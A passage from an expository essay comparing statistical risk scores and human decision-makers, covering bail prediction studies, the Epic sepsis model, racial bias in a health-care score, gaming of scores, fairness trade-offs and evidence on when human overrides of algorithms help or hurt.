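A more recent challenge is that untrained people can predict nearly as well as a risk score, which suggests that the score adds little. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

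But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the participants learned after each answer whether they were right. In studies without this feedback, people's predictions were considerably worse. Judges rarely find out so quickly how a case ended, and their files are much messier than a short description. Still, the experiment shows that a formula's advantage can be only three percentage points.

### Bail decisions in New York

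Most of these studies compared predictions, but *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a formula with New York City judges' real decisions about whether to release defendants or jail them until trial. The formula was a machine-learning model that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

The main obstacle was selective labels, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. D'Amour (2025) still treats this as the field's core problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. One remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts, but this fails if judges jail people for good reasons missing from the record, such as a gang tattoo.

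Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Courts in New York assign cases more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants on average. Suppose each gets 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss court. Now let the model pick out the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900. If 60 of those missed court, jailing them would have left 800 people free and 120 missed appearances. That is 20% fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number in jail, and every outcome in the calculation is known. (The numbers are invented.)

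The method can show whom a lenient judge should have jailed, but not what would happen if courts followed the model and released people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to try a range of assumptions about those people.

In their simulation, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A city could choose either option or something in between. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure doesn't imply an equal fall in robberies, although simulated crime fell in every category, including violent crime.

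The gains come largely from the riskiest defendants. Judges release fewer people as predicted risk rises, but the decline levels off at high risk. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48%. The additional people jailed by strict judges came from all levels of risk, so strict judges weren't simply using a lower cut-off than lenient ones.

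The current charge seems to mislead judges. They were most likely to release a high-risk person when the charge was minor, and they tended to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated Goldberg's exercise by training a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. This model also did better than the judges at reducing crime.

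Few courts use a model as sophisticated as New York's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use for this kind of work, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most courts that use a score have a simple one, like Dane County's, which did no better than the judge. More complex models may not always help, because a typical criminal record contains only a few facts, and simulations have given conflicting results on whether machine learning beats older methods.

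### Mistakes, private information and other aims

A judge who departs from the model may not be making a mistake, because the judge may have information the model lacks or other aims. For example, jailing a parent harms the children, and a judge may accept a somewhat higher risk to avoid that. If researchers score such a decision only on missed court dates, they count a deliberate trade-off as an error.

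Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail, where the law allows judges to consider little except the risk. They also checked some of the other aims judges might have. The model could reduce both crime and racial disparities, and it kept its advantage after they allowed for judges possibly favouring people with jobs or spouses. The same comparison would be much harder to interpret in sentencing, where punishment is itself an aim.

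*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) asks what can be proved about judges' prediction mistakes with fewer assumptions about the judges. It first shows that no mistake can be proved if a judge may care about every characteristic of a defendant, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way had they been released, because any pattern of decisions could then be rational.

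Rambachan therefore adds two assumptions. The first is that some characteristics, such as a history of missed court dates, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. The second is that the outcomes of similar people released by more lenient judges set an upper limit on how often the jailed defendants would have missed court. Suppose a judge released a group of people who missed court 45% of the time, and jailed others of the same race who would have missed it at most 35% of the time. Whatever the judge saw in the courtroom, the people released were riskier than those jailed. No consistent set of aims can justify that unless the judge cares about one of the characteristics in the first assumption for reasons other than risk.

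By this test, at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher, because the test can't distinguish many mistakes from unusual aims or private knowledge. The result is also consistent with most judges making no systematic mistakes. The errors were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated too much alike. This fits the flat curve that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

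Rambachan's 2022 working paper estimates what would happen if the algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. It measures the result as a weighted average of missed court dates and people jailed, and assumes the worst case that the data allow. Giving the algorithm only the decisions at the two extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, never worsened the result and improved it by up to 20%. Giving it all of those judges' decisions made the result up to 25% worse under some weightings. The judges' decisions about medium-risk defendants may therefore draw on something useful that the algorithm lacks.

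## Where formulas fail and experts may not

A formula that predicts better than experts on average can still be badly wrong about a particular case, or about thousands of cases after conditions change. If the formula's result is binding, nobody handling a case can correct the error.

### Missing facts and broken legs

Meehl, whose 1954 review made the case for formulas, also gave the standard example against following them blindly. In his example, an equation based on age, academic field and introversion gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. In a broken-leg case, a person can see a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. It is rarely practical to add such facts to the formula, because each one appears too seldom in past records for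 anyone to estimate its weight.

The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first hour after a patient arrives, the current version gives no reliable score without a blood count. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model at four US health systems, between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the diagnostic criteria within that hour, before any blood count was available. A nurse can at least see that such a patient is feverish and confused.

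But Meehl also warned that experts see broken legs too often. A real broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. Most of the reasons experts give for departing from a formula are harder to verify and less certain to change the outcome. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. It is wrong in ten cases because of a real broken leg, and right in 80% of the rest. An expert who reverses only those ten predictions gains ten correct answers. If the expert also reverses 50 ordinary predictions, mistaking them for broken legs, 40 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become right. The expert then gets 20 fewer answers right than the formula alone. With these numbers, mistakenly reversing 17 ordinary predictions is enough to cancel the gain from the ten real broken legs.

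The example assumes that the expert's hunches are worthless in ordinary cases, but some hunches have value. A few of OpenAI's testers, for instance, felt that a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off, despite good test results. Still, a fact that a colleague could check is a much better reason for an exception than a feeling about the case.

### Changed conditions and the Epic sepsis model

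Developers fit a formula to past cases from particular places, so it may fail elsewhere or later. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only about one in eight hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

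Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the gap between Epic's figures and the Michigan researchers' result came from how each defined sepsis. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could do well partly by detecting that doctors were already worried. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after doctors had acted.

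The first version of the Epic sepsis model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs in outside tests from 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

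COVID-19 changed who was in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been right, though staff still had to deal with them.

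In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune to their own records. It is clearly better than the first, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that borrowed another's cut-off could miss many more patients than it expected. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

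The model's measured performance still depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing doctors the scores. Across three standard definitions, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the alerts save lives.

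Defenders of formulas can reply that changed conditions also mislead experts (no doctor had experience of COVID-19 in early 2020) and that a formula is easier to retest and repair. The second version supports them. However, somebody has to do the testing and install the repaired version, and in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

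### The wrong target

A score can also predict the wrong target well. US health systems use commercial scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these scores, with data on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

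The programme was for people with great health needs, but the score predicted how much their care would cost in the following year. Cost tends to rise with need, since sicker people usually need more care. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. At the score for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing that gap would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

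The developer had left race out of the data, and the score was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so the usual checks would have shown no problem.

Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the error, but they barely did. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness from each band would have raised that share to 26.9%. Changing the score's target worked much better than relying on the doctors. When Obermeyer and colleagues and the developer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

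The repair was possible because the hospital had records of illness as well as cost. Sometimes nobody has recorded the right target. An employer who wants to predict who will be a "good" employee has to choose something measurable to represent "good". Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of punctuality, which would count against people who can only afford to live far from work.

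### Gaming and Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law, as this is known, is a problem for approval rules because a fact about applicants may predict risk well only while they have no reason to change it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and half have savings. Of those with savings, 4% would default, and of those without, 16%. A lender that approves only people with savings has a default rate of 4%. Once applicants learn the rule, half of those without savings borrow money from a relative for a week, show the lender the balance and give the money back. The lender now approves 750 people and can expect 20 defaults from the real savers and 40 from the others, a rate of 8%. If everyone without savings does this, the lender approves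 all 1,000 and the rate is 10%, the same as with no score.

People who know how a score is calculated may manipulate it. Colombia used a poverty score to determine which households could get social benefits. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that, after local officials learned the formula, suspiciously many households began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off.

Applicants can respond to a score without gaming it. Those who build up savings and keep them may become safer borrowers. A lender can also make cheating harder, for instance by asking for two years of balances instead of a single day's, and it can refit the formula as behaviour changes. (Real credit scores face the same problem.) Keeping the formula secret helps too, but then refused applicants can't find out why they were refused. Applicants also try to influence human judges, with rehearsed answers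 and smart clothes, and few institutions measure how often that works.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Some objections concern differences between groups that better data won't remove. Suppose a court flags defendants as high-risk. One standard of fairness is equal error rates, which means that among people who would reoffend, members of each group are equally likely to be flagged, and the same is true among people who wouldn't. Another is equal predictive value, which means that flagged defendants are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. An imperfect score can't meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, even though both sound like minimum requirements.

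Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 people. In group A, 500 would reoffend, and in group B, 200 would. In both groups, the score flags 80% of those who would reoffend and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 80% | 50% |

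The two groups have equal error rates, but a flag is right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. To raise group B's figure to 80% while still catching 160 reoffenders, the court could wrongly flag only 40 people. That is 5% of the 800 who wouldn't reoffend, compared with 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

Different numbers don't help. Let p be the share of a group who would reoffend, t the share of those whom the score flags, and v the share of flags that are right. Correct flags make up tp of the group, so wrong flags make up tp(1 − v)/v. Dividing by the people who wouldn't reoffend gives

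wrongly flagged share = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If t and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the wrongly flagged share must differ too. The only exceptions are a score whose flags are always right (v = 1) and one that catches nobody (t = 0).

This was behind the dispute over the COMPAS score. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher-risk. The company answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were broadly correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most studies of such tools report only predictive value, so their finding that the tools work about equally well across racial groups might not hold for error rates.

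The same arithmetic applies to anyone who sorts people into two categories, so the conflict isn't a reason to prefer judges. With a formula, people can at least calculate the rates and decide which inequality is worse. But the rates depend on the records. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they record more of its residents' offences, and part of the difference in p may be due to policing.

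### Reasons and responsibility

A person refused because of a score might have a complaint even if the score is accurate, hard to game and fair by either standard. Someone who loses a benefit or their freedom is owed a justification that they can check and contest. A score may show only that other people with similar records often turned out badly, which is not this person's doing. They are also owed a decision-maker who is accountable for the result. Under a binding rule, the official who delivers the refusal can't change it, the programmer never saw the case, and the manager approved the scoring system without deciding the individual case.

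The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal is the best-known example. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of errors and fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications but, according to Amnesty International, were not told why a score was high. The authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ran to tens of thousands of euros for some families. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no proper answer. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

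The case is a better argument for requiring reasons than for leaving decisions to officials. Officials did review the high-scoring applications, and the model was only one part of the scandal. Some of the worst harm came from a strict reading of the law, under which a small mistake could cost a family the whole year's benefit, and from fraud investigations that people ran. The parents lacked an explanation and someone willing to correct the mistake, and an official's sign-off guarantees neither. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes a similar point about partly automated decisions, which officials may rubber-stamp if they lack the time or skill to do more.

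The reasons a human decision-maker gives may not be the real ones either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. US federal courts say they apply tests with up to 13 factors in trademark cases, but two factors appear to decide the outcome. With a simple points score, by contrast, a refused applicant can see exactly which facts counted and by how much.

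Unaided officials also make serious errors, but each refusal comes with its own plausible reasons, so the pattern appears only when researchers collect many decisions. Studies of US asylum courts have found extreme differences between judges who are assigned cases at random, so an applicant's outcome can depend heavily on which judge they get. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming less likely to approve an applicant just because they approved the previous one.

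A formula can expose bias in human decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program to sort applications by imitating its selectors' past choices. The program turned out to discriminate against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the selectors apparently had for years. Goldberg's models also kept the biases of the clinicians they imitated.

This advantage depends on outsiders being able to examine the formula or its results, and many developers treat both as trade secrets. A shared formula also repeats its errors wherever it is used. A harsh judge affects only the people in that judge's court, and an applicant whom one loan officer misjudges can try another bank. But if every bank uses the same score, they will all make the same mistake about that applicant.

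## What happens when people may override the score

Many institutions let someone overrule a formula to compensate for its weaknesses. That person can catch a decisive fact the formula leaves out or notice that conditions have changed, but can also overturn decisions the formula got right. Whether overrides help on balance depends partly on how many errors they correct and how many they introduce.

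### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose an approval rule gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers override it in 150 cases. If the rule was wrong in 60 of those cases and right in the other 90, the overrides correct 60 errors and add 90 new ones. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 130.

These reviewers were better than chance at choosing which decisions to override. They corrected 60% of the rule's errors and overturned only 10% of its right answers. Their 150 overrides corrected 60 errors and created 90, whereas 150 random overrides would have corrected about 15 and created 135. The reviewers still made the results worse, because the rule was right nine times as often as it was wrong.

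In a yes-or-no decision, an override is right exactly when the rule was wrong. Overrides therefore reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right, and here only 40% were. The same condition can be written in terms of skill. Let e be the rule's error rate, h the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and s the share of its right answers that they spoil. Overrides help if

h × e > s × (1 − e)

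When the rule errs in 10% of cases, overrides reduce total errors only if h is more than nine times s. For these reviewers h was six times s, so their overrides increased the number of errors. If a worse rule erred in 200 of the 1,000 cases, the same reviewers would correct 120 errors and create 80, reducing the total from 200 to 160.

The condition changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. As before, B is the gain from a good approval and L is the loss from a bad one. A reviewer who turns an approval into a refusal saves L when right and gives up B when wrong, so these overrides help on balance if more than B/(B + L) of them are right. Turning refusals into approvals helps on balance only if more than L/(B + L) of those overrides are right. For the lender that gains 1 on a good loan and loses 19 on a default, the two thresholds are 5% and 95%.

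With those costs, 130 errors could cost the lender much less than 100. If all 150 overrides were refusals, the lender would save 60 × 19 = 1,140 on bad loans and give up 90 on good ones. If they were all approvals, it would gain 60 and lose 1,710. The loan officers in Zhejiang often used overrides to approve loans, which takes greater accuracy to be profitable.

### Bail judges with a score in front of them

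Because of selective labels, nobody can simply count how many bail decisions overrides corrected and how many they spoiled. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to measure the value of overrides anyway. They asked whether judges who already have a score improve on it, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues had asked whether a model could beat judges.

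The study used 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The recommendation had some influence, as release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where it switched from release to detain. Albright shows in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations can affect judges separately from the prediction behind them. But judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and they did so in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

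A judge may override a score because they are stricter or more lenient than whoever set the cut-off, so overrides alone don't show how well the judge predicts misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. If the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores would have had a misconduct rate of 13%, the judge's discretion raises the rate by three percentage points. A strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the score does would show no difference.

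The 13% is hard to estimate because the judge jailed some of the people whom the score would have released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Among people below a given score, some judges release 80%, some 90% and some nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, then extended the line to 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free. They repeated this at other scores to get a benchmark for every release rate. The extension is short because many judges release almost everybody with a low score.

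On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the score would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. Compared with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built, 95% did worse.

The paper's evidence that most judges' overrides made things worse is stronger than its evidence for two more startling claims. The first is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate has a much wider margin of error than the main result, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The second is that judges jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released. The researchers estimate that releasing every defendant would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared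 with 15.9% among the people judges did release, but the 14.7% figure could easily be off by two points.

It seems unlikely that the judges' pursuit of goals other than low misconduct explains the result. The law in this city barred them from pursuing other goals, and the result barely changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. It also held within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge.

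However, the judges had little chance to discover a decisive fact that the score left out. They generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes and at which they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore better evidence about quick overrides based on a file than about overrides by an official who investigates the case. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding from hiring, where managers who more frequently overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees.

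### What the better judges attend to

To find out what separates good overrides from bad ones, the researchers split the judges into those who very probably did worse than the score and everyone else. The second group included judges with only a modest chance of beating the score, but overall it cut misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the score. The first group raised misconduct by 3.5 points.

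The two groups of judges overrode the score equally often, at the same levels of risk, and gave similar weight to the facts in it, but they used other facts differently. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicted misconduct very well. They were easier on defendants for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to other people, which did predict misconduct.

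The weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. Cash bail only works as intended if the judge can guess what the defendant can afford, and the report contained no information about that. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

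Vivid events also affected the groups differently. After weaker judges heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change measurably. In the earlier framework, the better judges used U, the relevant facts outside the record, while the weaker ones reacted to ε, the striking cues that predict little.

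A court could not reliably keep discretion for the best judges and withdraw it from the rest, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise, even with hundreds of cases each on average. Skill does seem to last, since a judge's results in the first half of the data predicted those in the second half fairly well. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict who was good. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The researchers suggest that regular feedback on released defendants might help judges learn which outside facts matter.

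### The Dane County trial and the choice of cut-off

The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment seems to support the opposite conclusion, since following every recommendation there would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge ordered. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

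The overrides looked much like those in the mid-Atlantic city. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge rejected 48% of the cash bail recommendations that were shown and 11% of those for release on a signature. Yet the assessment of the judges was favourable in one place and mostly unfavourable in the other.

The cut-off is probably part of the explanation. The Dane County recommendations called for cash bail in 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in only 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the recommendations as they stood, so any unnecessary bail caused by the rule's strictness counted against it. Comparing the two at the same release rate, as in the mid-Atlantic study, removes that difference. The trial is good evidence against making this rule binding, but it doesn't show that the judge ranked defendants better than the score did. With a more lenient cut-off,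 the score might have matched or beaten the judge.

The trial also found no clear sign that seeing the recommendations helped the judge override the right ones. The share of people released on a signature hardly moved, at 74.8% without the recommendation and 74.4% with it. (A large language model that the researchers tried in place of the judge in 2024 did worse as well, but today's models are far stronger.)

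Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia that a score's influence can also fade, so a trial covering only a new tool's first months may overstate its lasting effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Child-welfare screening

Staff who screen reports of child abuse are better placed than the bail judges to notice what a score has missed, because they read an account of what has just happened to the child. They also have many errors to correct. According to *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a field experiment with one such score, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated.

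The best evidence that staff can catch a faulty score comes from Allegheny County, where a glitch miscalculated some of the screening tool's inputs and staff saw the wrong score for some families. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

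The workers may not have realised that anything was broken. They also had the family's records, and anyone who gave those more weight than the score would have departed from the score most when the two disagreed. Either way, they kept some wrong scores from leading to wrong decisions. Many of the errors were mild, so we can't tell from this accident how staff would cope with a badly broken tool. A later study of the same glitch, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for it.

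The same independence can make a correct score useless. In Douglas County, Colorado, Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20, much like Allegheny County's, but only after they had reached a first decision. The researchers found two cases in which a high score changed that decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at cuts that may have come from scratching. Overall, the scores were not significantly associated with whether a team ordered an investigation.

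Middling scores frustrated the caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed how often children with each score ended up in care, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the score. They also had no agreed cut-off, so a score of 12 couldn't give them a yes-or-no answer.

When a score contradicted a team's judgement, its members looked for faults in the score instead of reconsidering the case. Some of their objections were sound. The score did not use the new report, so it could not reflect an injury the child had just suffered. Other objections were mistaken, such as the assumption that the score counted the parents' criminal records. The transcripts contain no criticism of a score that matched the team's judgement, which suggests that caseworkers were partly using the score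 to confirm what they already thought.

A score sometimes improves these decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 children referred to child protection in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them. Their decisions about lower-risk children changed little, and later referrals for maltreatment fell. Maltreatment itself may not have fallen by as much, since some of it goes unreported, but this is a better result than most studies of such tools have found. As in the Colorado transcripts, people responded to the extreme scores.

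### When a person and an algorithm do better together

Supporters of overrides usually hope that a person with a score will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

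The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. The combination of people and AI scored −0.23 against whichever of the two was better alone, a small but statistically significant loss, and +0.64 against people alone, a fairly large gain. An institution can therefore report truthfully that AI advice improved its staff's decisions, even if using the AI alone would have improved them more.

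The average hides a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of +0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments in the review shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
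| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong equally often in both tasks, so the difference must come from how well people chose when to disagree with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference on average.

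The overall loss may be slightly exaggerated, because using the better of two imperfectly measured performances as the benchmark tends to set the benchmark too high. Many of the participants were students or people recruited online, not experts making decisions with real consequences. On the other hand, AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so there are probably many more tasks now where the AI is better and human changes do harm.

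*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve them.

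The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds. The correct probability is then 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. If the AI also predicts a higher risk because of the same shadow, a radiologist who treats this as new evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 9, and arrive at 50%.

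In the researchers' model, giving good advice too little weight could not have done harm by itself, because the person still gains something from the advice. But counting shared evidence twice can leave someone worse off than with no advice. In the experiment, the AI's predictions helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement properly.

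Officials who use risk scores may similarly count the same evidence twice. A judge who sees a long criminal record and then a high score may take the score as further evidence of risk, when it is high mainly because of the record.

### Algorithm aversion and misplaced trust

Psychologists have an older explanation for why people reject good advice from a formula: algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their pay either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. People forgave similar mistakes more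 easily in a human forecaster.

Even a very good risk score makes mistakes, and anyone who uses one for long enough will see some of them. This might help explain the score's fading influence in Virginia, although nobody has shown that it does. Overconfidence may also matter. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so they could undervalue its advice and still rely on it.

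People can also be too slow to correct a machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) sent 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making the 5 too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grader.

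When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the correct mark if they believed the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the correct mark was 22% larger under the AI label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

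Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign that the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, and gave those ratings only after they had marked the work. The effect is also small compared with a more basic failure to correct wrong marks. Even when teachers had a checklist and the mark was attributed to a colleague, they left nearly half of a three-point error in place on average.

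## Why people defer to automated advice, and the evidence from aviation

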